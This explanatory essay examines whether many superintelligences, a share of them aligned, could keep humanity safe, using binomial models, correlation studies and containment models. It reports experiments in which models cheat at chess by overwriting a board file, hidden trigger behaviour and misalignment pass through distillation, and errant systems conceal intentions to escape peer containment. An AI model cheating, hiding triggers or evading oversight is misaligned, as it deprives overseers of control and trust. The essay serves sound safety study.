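# Critical mass in multipolar AI futures: how many aligned superintelligences humanity needs to survive

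## What is the critical-mass argument?

In AI safety, the critical-mass argument is the claim that humanity could survive a future in which many superintelligent AI systems share power, even if most of them had no interest in keeping people alive, provided that enough of them did. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, philosophers then at Rutgers University and Australian Catholic University, made the argument in "The Polarity Problem", a 2023 draft. They called the sufficient number a "critical mass" and did not say how large it is.

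### Superintelligence, alignment and polarity

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both definitions concern only ability. Bostrom holds that ability and goals can vary independently (the orthogonality thesis), so a system could outthink every human institution and still pursue nothing that any human wants.

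Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a system aligned when its values match those of humanity, which is the usual loose sense. But *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that an AI that faithfully pursues human goals will pursue bad ones if the humans it answers to are thoughtless or malicious. For the question of survival, a narrower sense is more useful, in which an aligned system would act to keep humanity alive and spend resources on doing so, and a misaligned system would not. A system that loyally served a dictator bent on killing everyone else would be misaligned in this sense, as would a system that bore people no ill will but had other uses for the land they live on.

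"Survival" can also mean several things. *AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that shares an author with the draft, defines failure to survive as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not count as failure a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a stricter standard, under which the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans is enough for catastrophe. The choice of definition affects the size of the critical mass, since a few aligned systems might keep people alive and fairly free even if they could not keep people in charge.

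"Unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations, where they describe how many centres of power the world has. In a unipolar outcome, one superintelligence dominates the future. Bostrom calls a world with a single effective decision-maker at the top a "singleton". In a multipolar outcome, several superintelligences shape the future and none can dominate the rest. Opinions differ on which is more likely. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects a multipolar world because returns to intelligence diminish, hardware scales slowly and competitors stay close together, and adds that a singleton would have to be perfectly aligned at the first attempt. Carlsmith warns against reading too much into the distinction, because many misaligned systems, competing and cooperating with one another, can shut humans out of power as thoroughly as one can.

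Bostrom gave multipolar scenarios only one chapter of his book. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary from early 2015, he observed that such a world might arise by itself or because people wanted it for safety, and that forecasting it requires working out how the agents would interact. The first part of the chapter is mostly about economics. If machine substitutes for labour are cheap and property rights are strong, wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, and the owners of capital collect all the income. If new minds draw on a common pool of resources, their population grows until the resources limit it. In this analysis, human welfare depends on owning capital or on the generosity of those who do, and the number of AI systems on humanity's side is not a factor. One participant in the reading group came closer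 to the critical-mass idea, suggesting that people might deliberately make many copies of a nearly finished superintelligence so that competition among them would improve humanity's chances.

### The ten per cent thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein spend most of their draft using a model of attack and defence times to study whether a unipolar or a multipolar outcome is more likely. The safety argument comes earlier and takes up only a few paragraphs. They include it to show why polarity matters.

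The critical-mass argument concerns artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that make and carry out plans using models of the world good enough to represent what they would gain from having power. They seek power, and they improve themselves whenever they can, which is the basis for assuming that whichever AGIs survive will eventually be superintelligent. All of this also holds for the aligned AGIs, which advocate for humanity but accumulate power too.

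Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose for the sake of argument that the base rate of alignment is ten per cent, meaning that each new AGI has a one in ten chance of having values aligned with humanity's. They then compare a world in which a single superintelligence has defeated all its rivals with one in which a large population of superintelligences coordinates and competes.

If each superintelligence has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, a single winner gives humanity roughly a ten per cent chance of safety. In a large population, about ten per cent of the superintelligences will almost certainly be aligned, provided that each one's alignment is independent of the others'. This follows from the law of large numbers, which also explains why about half of a thousand coin tosses come up heads. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the population is probably better for humanity, because a tenth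 of it will be humanity's "aligned advocates".

The one-in-ten figure is a probability for the single system and a proportion for the population. With a single system, humanity has a 10% chance of getting an unopposed guardian and a 90% chance of getting nothing. With a population, about a tenth of the systems are aligned nearly every time. Whether that is better for humanity depends on whether so small a share can provide some protection or is too small to help at all.

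The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the single winner is a random draw from the pool. Systems that share designs and training data may well come out aligned or misaligned together, which would violate the first assumption. The second would fail if alignment made a system slightly less capable, an effect known as the "alignment tax", which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention as a possibility near the end of the draft. Misaligned systems would then win the race more than nine times in ten, and the unipolar gamble would be worse than in the thought experiment.

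### Two routes to survival, and a reservation

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude from this that humanity could survive a multipolar outcome in two ways. The first is for a critical mass of superintelligences to turn out aligned, which could happen even if alignment is fairly unlikely for any given system. The second is for humanity to join a coalition. Even if most superintelligences are misaligned, humanity might have influence as a member of an alliance, much as small states do in multilateral coalitions.

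A critical mass relies on aligned systems that protect people for people's own sake, whereas a coalition relies on what humanity can offer to systems that have no such concern. In principle, a coalition could therefore succeed without any aligned systems.

The hard part of the argument is explaining what humanity could offer the superintelligences. John Wentworth's essay *Godzilla Strategies* argues that plans relying on one AI to restrain another are brittle and that nobody can recover from their errors. In the comments, one reader likewise compared humanity to small states, which do better when several superpowers compete for their allegiance. A reply countered that humans in a contest among superintelligences would be like people in a Godzilla film, whose help is worth less to the monster than the freedom to step on them.

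Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even misaligned superintelligences would refrain from taking everything if people could flee from one to a rival, because each would have to compete for them. Humanity could then survive even if none of the superintelligences were aligned. This requires that people can leave and that they still produce something a superintelligence would find worth competing for.

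Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a reservation about both routes. Multiple superintelligences could fight, and keep fighting without any of them winning, and humanity might become a "civilian casualty" no matter how many of them were on its side. They concede that if persistent conflict is likely enough, humanity might do better to take the one-time gamble on a single system, but they do not estimate how likely it is. Their "tentative judgment" is that multipolar outcomes are safer in expectation, and they tell readers who think the opposite to reverse the direction of every safety recommendation in the draft. They also have doubts about one of the most obvious recommendations, increasing the number of AGI projects. This would make a multipolar outcome more likely, but it would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems, or to detect and disable the dangerous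 ones, and so might not improve safety overall.

"The Polarity Problem" appears to have remained a draft. A copy from July 2026 is still labeled as one and still includes the original request for feedback. Simon Goldstein's page on the Center for AI Safety website lists no journal for it, but lists another paper by him and his co-author, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, as published in *AI & Society*. An online bibliography of computer-science papers has five entries for Kirk-Giannini from 2024 and 2025, and "The Polarity Problem" is not among them.

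Goldstein later took up related questions. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war to conflict between AI and people. *AI Survival Stories* sorts the ways humanity might survive into four types, two of which apply once AI is extremely powerful: the goals of the powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity, or humans reliably detect and disable the systems that would. A critical mass fits neither type neatly, because some of the systems do have dangerous goals and other AI systems, rather than humans, hold them back.

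### "Sufficiently many Godzillas"

An earlier and simpler form of the idea appeared on the forum LessWrong in August 2022, when the pseudonymous user 142857 posted "Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy". The title refers to Wentworth's essay, which used the image of asking Godzilla to save Japan from Mega-Godzilla, borrowed from a comic piece about computer hardware. 142857 proposed building many different AGIs at the same time. If alignment sometimes happens by default, a large enough group will include some aligned systems. Those might overcome the rest because they would all work in the same direction, while the misaligned systems would pursue goals of their own, most of them not directly opposed to the aligned systems' goals.

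142857 asked readers to rank four scenarios, on the assumption that all the systems have about the same cognitive power:

| Scenario | AGIs | Aligned AGIs | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, with a 10% chance | all or nothing |
| B | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| C | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| D | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment is in effect a choice between A and D. One reader of the post reversed the two philosophers' ranking, giving humanity almost a ten per cent chance in A and about zero in the others, and cited Wentworth in support. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) takes the opposite extreme, concluding that competition among many AIs is better for humanity than dominance by one in every possible final scenario, though it grants that people could still be miserable.

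### A number, a share of systems, or a share of power

Scenarios B, C and D also show that "how many" is ambiguous. Suppose the critical mass is an absolute number, say ten. Then B falls short, C has just enough aligned systems, and D has a hundred times as many as it needs. A fixed number makes sense if the amount of protective work is fixed, such as guarding a few refuges. It also makes larger populations look better almost without limit, since even if only one system in a thousand were aligned, a population of ten thousand would be expected to include ten aligned systems.

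If the critical mass is a share of systems, B, C and D give the same result, because D has a thousand times as many protectors as B but also a thousand times as many systems to protect people from. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's appeal to the law of large numbers is about a share, although "a critical mass of AGI superintelligences" could equally mean a number. In a footnote, they raise the possibility that safety keeps rising as AGIs are added. That would follow if a fixed number of protectors were enough. If a share is required, it would generally hold only where the base rate is above that share.

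Others think additional systems are dangerous in themselves. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum essay, considers superintelligences that obey their human controllers. It concludes that humanity could plausibly survive if a few governments controlled a handful of them, but only if the number stayed small.

The share of power is also distinct from the share of systems. 142857 assumed equal cognitive power to keep the comparison simple, which makes the share of systems a fair stand-in for the share of power. Without that assumption, the one aligned system in scenario B might run half the world's data centres, and the ten in scenario C might run almost none. The comparison with small states in coalitions also concerns shares of power, because it involves actors with very unequal power.

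None of these readings requires an aligned majority. An aligned minority can protect people if it can ensure that any other system would have more to lose than to gain by harming them. Many misaligned systems might have little to gain, since what people need to stay alive could be a small part of what a superintelligence has available. 142857's point about scattered goals also supports this, because ninety misaligned systems with different aims would not act as a single bloc. But this only shows that the critical mass *could* be less than half. If one misaligned system could kill everyone before the others had time to react, even an aligned share of 99 per cent might be too small.

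### The missing threshold

The survival threshold, θ, is the smallest share of superintelligences that must be aligned for humanity to survive, and *p* is the base rate of alignment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for a population of superintelligences depends on *p* being higher than θ. They set *p* at ten per cent but don't give a value for θ.

If θ is five per cent, a large population with a ten per cent base rate will almost always exceed it, and humanity's chance of survival rises from one in ten to nearly certain, leaving aside the risk of war. If θ is twenty per cent, the same law of large numbers makes it nearly certain that the population falls short, and the chance of survival drops from one in ten to almost zero. A large population makes the outcome more predictable, which helps only if the base rate is above θ. The reader who put scenarios B, C and D at about zero in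 effect assumed a threshold above ten per cent, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assumed one below it. Neither side offered a way to find out where the threshold is.

Treating the critical mass as a fixed number avoids this difficulty, because a large enough population will contain that many aligned systems as long as *p* is above zero. But anyone who does this has to explain why the nine thousand misaligned systems in scenario D are no more dangerous to people than the nine in scenario B.

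## When is a population safer than a single system?

A simple model shows how much the answer depends on whether the base rate *p* is above or below the threshold θ. Suppose there are *N* superintelligences, each independently aligned with probability *p*, and humanity survives if at least θ*N* of them are aligned. This leaves out war, differences in power, and everything else the systems might do to one another. The ten per cent thought experiment leaves out the same things, so the model is a fair way to test what that experiment must assume to work.

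### The binomial model

Under these assumptions the number of aligned systems follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. Humanity's chance of survival is

P(survival) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every whole number *k* from θ*N* up to *N*,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* systems out of *N*. Each term is the chance that exactly *k* systems are aligned. With one system the sum has a single term and equals *p*.

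The aligned share averages *p* whatever the size of the population, but its standard deviation, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), shrinks as the population grows. For a base rate of 10%, the standard deviation is about 9.5 percentage points with ten systems, 3 points with a hundred and 0.3 points with ten thousand. So in a large population the share is almost always very close to *p*. As *N* grows, the chance of survival tends to 1 if θ is below *p* and to 0 if θ is above *p*.

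With a hundred systems and a base rate of 10%, humanity would survive about 98% of the time if the threshold were 5%, 55% if it were 10%, and 0.2% if it were 20%. With a single system, the chance of survival would be 10% in every case.

The rule that θ must be below *p* is exact only for very large populations. A hundred systems can be safer than one even when θ is slightly above *p*, because chance sometimes produces more aligned systems than expected. At a threshold of 14%, a hundred systems give a survival chance of about 12%, compared with 10% for a single system, but at 15% the chance falls to about 7%. Chance can also produce fewer aligned systems than expected, which lowers the odds of survival when θ is just below *p*. At θ = 9%, a hundred systems give a survival chance of about 68%, and a thousand give about 87%.

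Small populations behave differently, and a world with ten superintelligences is at least as easy to imagine as one with ten thousand. With ten systems and the same base rate, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%, and the chance that at least two are is 26%. Two out of ten is a threshold of 20%, at which a hundred systems gave humanity almost no chance. When the threshold is above the base rate, humanity needs an unusually high share of the systems to be aligned, which is much more likely in a small sample. Someone who suspected that θ was higher than *p* would therefore want few systems, even if extra systems brought no other danger.

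### What happens when systems share a draw

All of this assumes that the draws are independent, which simplifies the mathematics but is hard to believe about software. *"Redundant" AI alignment*, an essay that models many AIs policing one another, also draws their capabilities independently and lists dependent draws among its open questions.

A crude way to drop the assumption is to suppose that, with probability *c*, all the systems share a single draw, so that they are all aligned or all misaligned. Otherwise they are independent as before. The chance of survival is then

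P(survival) = *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (the chance under independence).

Suppose there are a hundred systems and the base rate *p* is 10%. Raising the correlation *c* from 0 to one half lowers the chance of survival from 98% to about 54% if the threshold is 5%, but raises it from 0.2% to about 5% if the threshold is 20%. Correlation moves the chance of survival towards *p*, which hurts when the threshold is low and helps when it is high. If *c* is 1, the hundred systems are in effect one system, and the chance of survival is 10% whatever the threshold.

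In this model, correlation multiplies the difference between the population and the single system by 1 − *c*, so it cannot change which option is better. Someone who favors the population at θ = 5% can therefore concede that correlation is high and still favor it, though its advantage would be much smaller.

Correlation could also take other forms. Suppose that five developers each build twenty systems, and that each developer's systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, independently of the other developers' systems. The hundred systems then amount to only five independent draws. The following table compares the cases, with illustrative figures for a base rate of 10%.

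| Threshold | One system | 100 independent systems | 100 systems, one shared draw half the time | Five developers with 20 systems each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | 54% | 41% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 32% | 41% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.2% | 5% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | under 0.01% | 5% | 8% |

Only in the last column does grouping the systems by developer change which option is safer. One aligned developer out of five supplies 20% of the systems, which is enough for any threshold up to 20%, and the chance of getting at least one such developer is 41%. At a threshold of 20%, the population is far worse than a single system if the draws are independent, but about four times better if they come in five blocks.

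The strength of the correlation alone does not determine the chance of survival either. With two developers and fifty systems each, any two systems have a correlation of about 0.5, almost the same as in the coin-flip model. Yet the chance of survival is 19% for every threshold up to a half, whereas the coin-flip model gave 54% at one end of the table and 5% at the other. Predicting the outcome requires knowing which systems resemble each other and how many separate chances of success the world has had.

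Outcomes can also be correlated without any copying, because nobody knows *p*. Suppose it is equally likely that alignment methods work badly, so that 1% of systems come out aligned, or moderately well, so that 19% do. The average is still 10%, and once the true rate is fixed, each draw is independent. Yet with a hundred systems, the chance of survival at θ = 5% is only about 50%, because in half of the cases the methods work badly and adding more systems would not help. At θ = 15%, the same uncertainty raises the chance from about 7% to about 44%. For a large population, the chance of survival as judged today depends mainly on how likely the true rate is to exceed θ. The law of large numbers, to which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein appeal, averages out luck in individual draws but does not protect against a mistake that all developers share.

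### The case for expecting correlation

Since 2020 some alignment researchers have expected a "homogeneous takeoff", in which advanced AI systems are all very similar, including in whether they are aligned. Their reasons are mostly economic. Training a frontier system costs far more than running it, so an organisation that has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to license the system than to build a rival. Those that built one anyway, such as a government unwilling to depend on a foreign model, would probably copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. And if developers used the first system to help build its successors, they could inherit its alignment or misalignment.

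On this view, aligned and misaligned superintelligences would rarely exist at the same time, so *c* would be close to 1. The critical-mass argument depends on a population with one aligned system in ten, which would almost never come about. Multipolarity would therefore offer little more protection than a single system.

The main objection is that systems built with the same algorithm can still differ in alignment. Developers adapt one model to different uses by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for each use. If alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, copies of one model could end up with different values. Defenders of the homogeneous view reply that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system only determines which task it does, and that its goals were settled earlier. A second objection is that people learn from failures. If the first system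 turned out to be misaligned, the next developer would have a reason to try a different method. That works only if the failure is visible and survivable, and if competitors do not copy the faulty method anyway.

The prediction has been less accurate about licensing than about copying methods, since several companies now train their own large models instead of licensing the leader's. If alignment is correlated across these models, the cause would have to be something like shared data, shared techniques or training on one another's output. Researchers have begun to measure some of these links, but not for superintelligence.

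### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two language models pick the same wrong option on questions that both answered incorrectly. It excludes questions that either model answered correctly, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by both being right.

One of their datasets came from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Every pair on the Hugging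 Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of those on Helm, agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more errors in common, as did models with the same architecture. After allowing for these factors, they still found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both had missed. The researchers could find no relationship between the two in public statements, but an undisclosed common origin seems more likely than coincidence. If so, outsiders may find it hard even to tell how many models are independent.

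The same study contains a small demonstration of what correlation does to redundancy. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random and independently, an applicant would be turned away by all of them with a probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a set of models, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The firms had made independent choices of model, but the models' judgements were so alike that nineteen extra firms gave many applicants little extra chance. (Some agreement is legitimate here, as a weak applicant may deserve to be rejected everywhere.)

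Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a stricter measure. They called it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, and its general form is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a value of 1 means they agree completely. The correction for chance matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option, not only its top choice.

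Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its band from other developers, so that closely related models would not inflate the result. Similarity rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not reduce it much.

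It is unclear how far this carries over to alignment, since a model that gets a chemistry question wrong has not shown any hostility to people. Models can share errors because every developer uses web text with the same gaps. Some shared errors may also come from faulty answer keys. When an official answer is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked as making an error, which would make accurate models in particular look more alike than they are. The finding about instruction tuning is more worrying, because developers use this training to try to shape how a model behaves, and it appears to go along with greater similarity across companies. Still, this does not come close to showing that their models would turn on people together.

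The shared errors bear more directly on whether AI systems could monitor one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy. An aligned system could likewise struggle to catch a misaligned one if both had the same blind spots. So correlation in ability could raise θ even if alignment were independent across systems.

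### Traits that pass from model to model

Alignment can also become correlated more directly through distillation, a widely used technique in which a "student" model learns by imitating the output of a "teacher". The student can also pick up traits of the teacher that have nothing to do with the training material, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the best-known example, a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls.

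*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested whether something closer to misbehaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way. It used a chess environment in which a model faces an engine that it can defeat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stores the board. Adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations made it try to cheat in every game. The teacher then produced 100,000 number sequences, and the students learned to match its probabilities for each next token. Although this training included no chess or cheating, the students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the same model without the training. Control students, trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher or from teachers with random vectors added, cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

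In another experiment, the team trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of these prompts, and never when the prompt contained a man's name or no name. This behaviour is a harmless stand-in for that of a system that behaves well until some condition is met. If such conditional behaviour can spread through filtered data, a developer could pass on a hidden fault to a whole line of systems without seeing an example of it.

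Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, worked with misalignment itself, in the modest sense of unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful answers. They fine-tuned teachers on harmful responses, such as bad medical or financial advice, and then used each teacher to train a student on harmless prompts. They tried three methods:

- the student copied the teacher's written answers;
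- the student matched the teacher's full probabilities over the next token in those answers;
- the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher merely scored them token by token.

Misalignment passed to the student in all three cases. In the third, the student trained on no text written by the teacher, yet the transfer was stronger than with plain copying. The researchers concluded that safe distillation depends on whether the teacher is aligned and that inspecting the data is not enough. They also found that an aligned teacher could restore a misaligned model. Distillation can therefore spread good behaviour as well as bad, as in the shared-draw model, where the whole population's alignment depends on one initial draw.

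The link seems to be much weaker between unrelated models. Dubiński and colleagues note that the original owl effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model but not when their base models differed, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as teacher and one of Alibaba's Qwen models as student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a teacher's trait is mostly a shift of its internal activations in one direction, called a "steering vector", and that the student learns roughly the same shift. Different models represent concepts differently, so the direction that represents "owl" in one model may have no meaning in another.

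To test this, they took directions for ten traits from a Qwen model and from OLMo, an open model of similar size, and checked whether adding the direction made a model better at predicting text that a teacher with the trait had written. Adding the direction helped most reliably when the text came from the same model. OLMo's directions made its predictions of Qwen's number sequences worse. Between two versions of OLMo, one tuned to follow instructions and the other to reason at length, the directions helped in every case. The benefit apparently depends on the models descending from a common ancestor. Models that different companies build on the same openly released model would meet that condition even if the companies had no other dealings.

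If Blank and colleagues' explanation is right, it also limits what can spread. Preferences that a single vector could not produce did not pass to the student, and a superintelligence's goals might well be too complicated for one vector to produce. Dubiński and colleagues have a partial counterexample. They trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill no other model would have had, and its student learned part of the skill from unrelated lists of words. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. The best steering vector they could find matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. So a student can learn more than a single vector can capture, although here it did so only when it saw the teacher's probabilities.

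Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the channel matters much in practice. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. They found that traits passed on best when the add-on was medium-sized, and that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves in about 50% of its answers when the opening instructions were the same as in training and about 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before training. They saw no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. The positive results in the other three studies also come from training with LoRA, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a company trains a model in full.

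This evidence counts against using a hundred independent draws in the binomial model. The version with five blocks looks closer to the truth, since alignment or misalignment could plausibly spread within one developer's line of models. There is good evidence that models from different developers share mistakes, but little evidence that they share values. None of these studies measures how often systems from two companies are both misaligned, which is the number required for the model, and it may be impossible to measure before those systems exist.

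### The price of diversity

If correlation makes a hundred systems equivalent to five independent draws, an obvious response is to make the systems more varied. In their draft, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are not sure that this would make people safer overall, just as they are not sure about adding AGI projects. A more varied population might have more to gain from trade, and a single AGI would be less likely to succeed in disabling all its rivals. But one alignment strategy might not work on all the different designs.

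They do not mention that varied systems are less likely to fail together, a benefit the binomial model shows. The model also allows a rough comparison of this benefit with the main drawback, since diversity makes the draws more independent but lowers *p* because many designs are harder to align.

Suppose developers build a hundred systems with one design and one method, and have a 50% chance of aligning all of them at once. Humanity's chance of survival is then 50%, whatever the threshold. Suppose instead that they use a hundred different designs with independent results, and that the chance for each falls to 10% because each design gets little attention. If the threshold θ is 5%, survival rises to 98%, so diversity more than makes up for the fivefold drop in the base rate. If the chance for each design falls to 5%, survival is 56%, and the two policies are about equally good. At 3%, survival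 is 18%. If θ is 20%, the varied population needs a base rate of about 20% just to match the uniform one, so the same drop to 10% would make survival very unlikely.

Diversity therefore adds little risk if the threshold is low, but if it is high, humanity can risk diversity only if alignment is fairly easy. Someone who believed that θ was above any base rate the varied designs could reach should prefer to put as much effort as possible into aligning a single design and gamble on the result. That is close to the unipolar bet that the critical-mass argument was supposed to improve on.

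The kind of variety among models also matters. Training them from separate starting points should block most subliminal transfer, if Blank and colleagues are right about how it works. It evidently does not stop models from making the same mistakes, because Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers and found that their errors overlapped more as the models improved. Models trained separately by ten companies might therefore avoid most subliminal transfer but still share many mistakes, particularly if all ten companies used the same alignment technique.

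## Does the number of aligned systems matter, or their power?

The binomial model counts every system equally, however powerful it is. But if a superintelligence turned on people, the others would have to stop it, and their success would depend on how capable they were and how well they worked together. *"Redundant" AI alignment* offers a simple model of this. The blog version is unsigned and undated, but its author appears to be Mckay Jensen, because another post on the blog, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, summarises a paper that the blogger wrote with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, and Jensen is that paper's only other author.

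Jensen imagines that people have learned to align an AI with any given person's wishes. They create many such AIs, tell each one to look after a different person, and rely on the others to shut down any that gets out of control. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *"Redundant" AI alignment*, Jensen adds that the model is mainly about AIs too advanced for people to supervise, which therefore have to supervise each other.

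### How the others contain an errant system

Jensen models *n* systems and draws each one's capability, a single number, at random from the same distribution. Each system also has some chance of turning errant, meaning it starts to act against humanity's general interest. The others contain it if their combined capacity, *C*, exceeds its capability. Jensen's four versions of the model differ in how *C* depends on the individual systems' capabilities.

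**Only the strongest counts.** If the systems can't combine their efforts at all, *C* is the capability of the strongest of the others. An errant system then escapes only if it is the most capable of all, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance that the most capable system turns errant. Adding systems doesn't lower that chance, and it raises it if more capable systems are more likely to turn errant, because the strongest of many tends to be more capable than the strongest of a few. Suppose the chance of turning errant rises steadily with a system's rank in the distribution of capability, from zero at the bottom to 10% at the top. A single random system would then turn errant 5% of the time, but the strongest of ten would do so about 9% of the time.

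**Capabilities add up.** If the systems cooperate perfectly, *C* is the sum of the others' capabilities. Again, only the most capable system can escape, but now its capability must exceed that sum. If each system's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the chance that the strongest system exceeds the rest combined is 1/(*n* − 1)!, which is about 4% for five systems and about one in 363,000 for ten. (This formula is not in the essay, but it follows from the essay's assumptions.) If a few systems are far ahead of the others, *n* must be much larger to make escape as unlikely.

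**Cooperation has a cost.** Real teams lose some effort to coordination. Jensen represents this with a collaboration cost *c*, so that a team of *M* systems has the capacity

*C* = *M*⁻ᶜ × (the sum of the team's capabilities),

and the systems choose whichever team gives the highest value. A team of *M* equally capable systems is then worth *M*^(1 − *c*) of them working alone. At *c* = 0.5, four equal systems do the work of two, and a hundred do the work of ten. At *c* = 0 cooperation is perfect again, and at *c* = 1 or above a team is never better than its strongest member.

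Jensen multiplies the team's capacity by an asymmetry *a* to account for capturing being easier or harder than escaping. If *a* is above 1, the captors have an advantage beyond their numbers, and escape may be impossible for any system. If *a* is below 1, the errant system has the advantage, and systems other than the strongest may escape too.

Another illustrative example shows how sensitive the outcome is to *c* and *a*. Suppose an errant system has a capability of 10, the other three have 6, 5 and 4, and *a* is 1. With perfect cooperation (*c* = 0), the three have a combined capacity of 15 and contain it easily. At *c* = 0.3, their capacity is 15 / 3^0.3, or about 10.8, which is just enough. At *c* = 0.5, it falls to about 8.7 and the errant system escapes. A smaller team wouldn't help, since the best two have a capacity of only 7.8. Containment by all three fails once *c* exceeds about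 0.37. Changing the asymmetry *a* can reverse these results. The three would succeed at *c* = 0.5 if *a* were above about 1.15, and fail at *c* = 0 if *a* were below two thirds.

The example also assumes that all three take part. Suppose the system with a capability of 6 is misaligned too and stays out. The remaining two have a capacity of at most 9, even if they cooperate perfectly, so the errant system escapes. If the third system joins the errant one, the two defenders face a capability of 16. Jensen's model excludes both possibilities because it counts every system except the one trying to escape towards *C*, including any that would turn errant themselves. The essay mentions errant systems that conceal their plans and help one another, but only as a complication for later work.

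### Jensen's priors, and a problem with the results

To get from the model to a probability of catastrophe, Jensen assigns a prior, or starting probability distribution, to each unknown.

| Quantity | Prior | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of turning errant | Beta(1, 19), the same at every capability | 5% on average |
| Collaboration cost *c* | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 on average |
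| Asymmetry *a* | log *a* is normal, with mean −1 and variance 1 | median of 0.37; favours the errant system 84% of the time |
| Capability, early on | log of capability is normal, with mean 1 and variance 1 | one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times the median |
| Capability, later | log of capability is normal, with mean 10 and variance 10 | one standard deviation above the median is about 24 times the median |

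The prior for *a* leans towards the errant system because such a system can hide its intentions until the best moment to escape. The capability distributions come from assuming that improvements arrive at random and that each multiplies a system's capability by some factor. The lucky systems therefore pull far ahead, whereas extreme outliers would be rare if each improvement only added a fixed amount.

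In the early scenario, where capabilities are still fairly similar, Jensen finds with 95% confidence that the probability of catastrophe with ten systems is at most 15%. Jensen is "very confident" that it is 1% or less with two hundred. In the later scenario, probabilities above 10% remain quite likely even with two hundred systems. Jensen would therefore recommend redundancy in the early stages of superhuman AI but expects it to become less effective, perhaps quickly.

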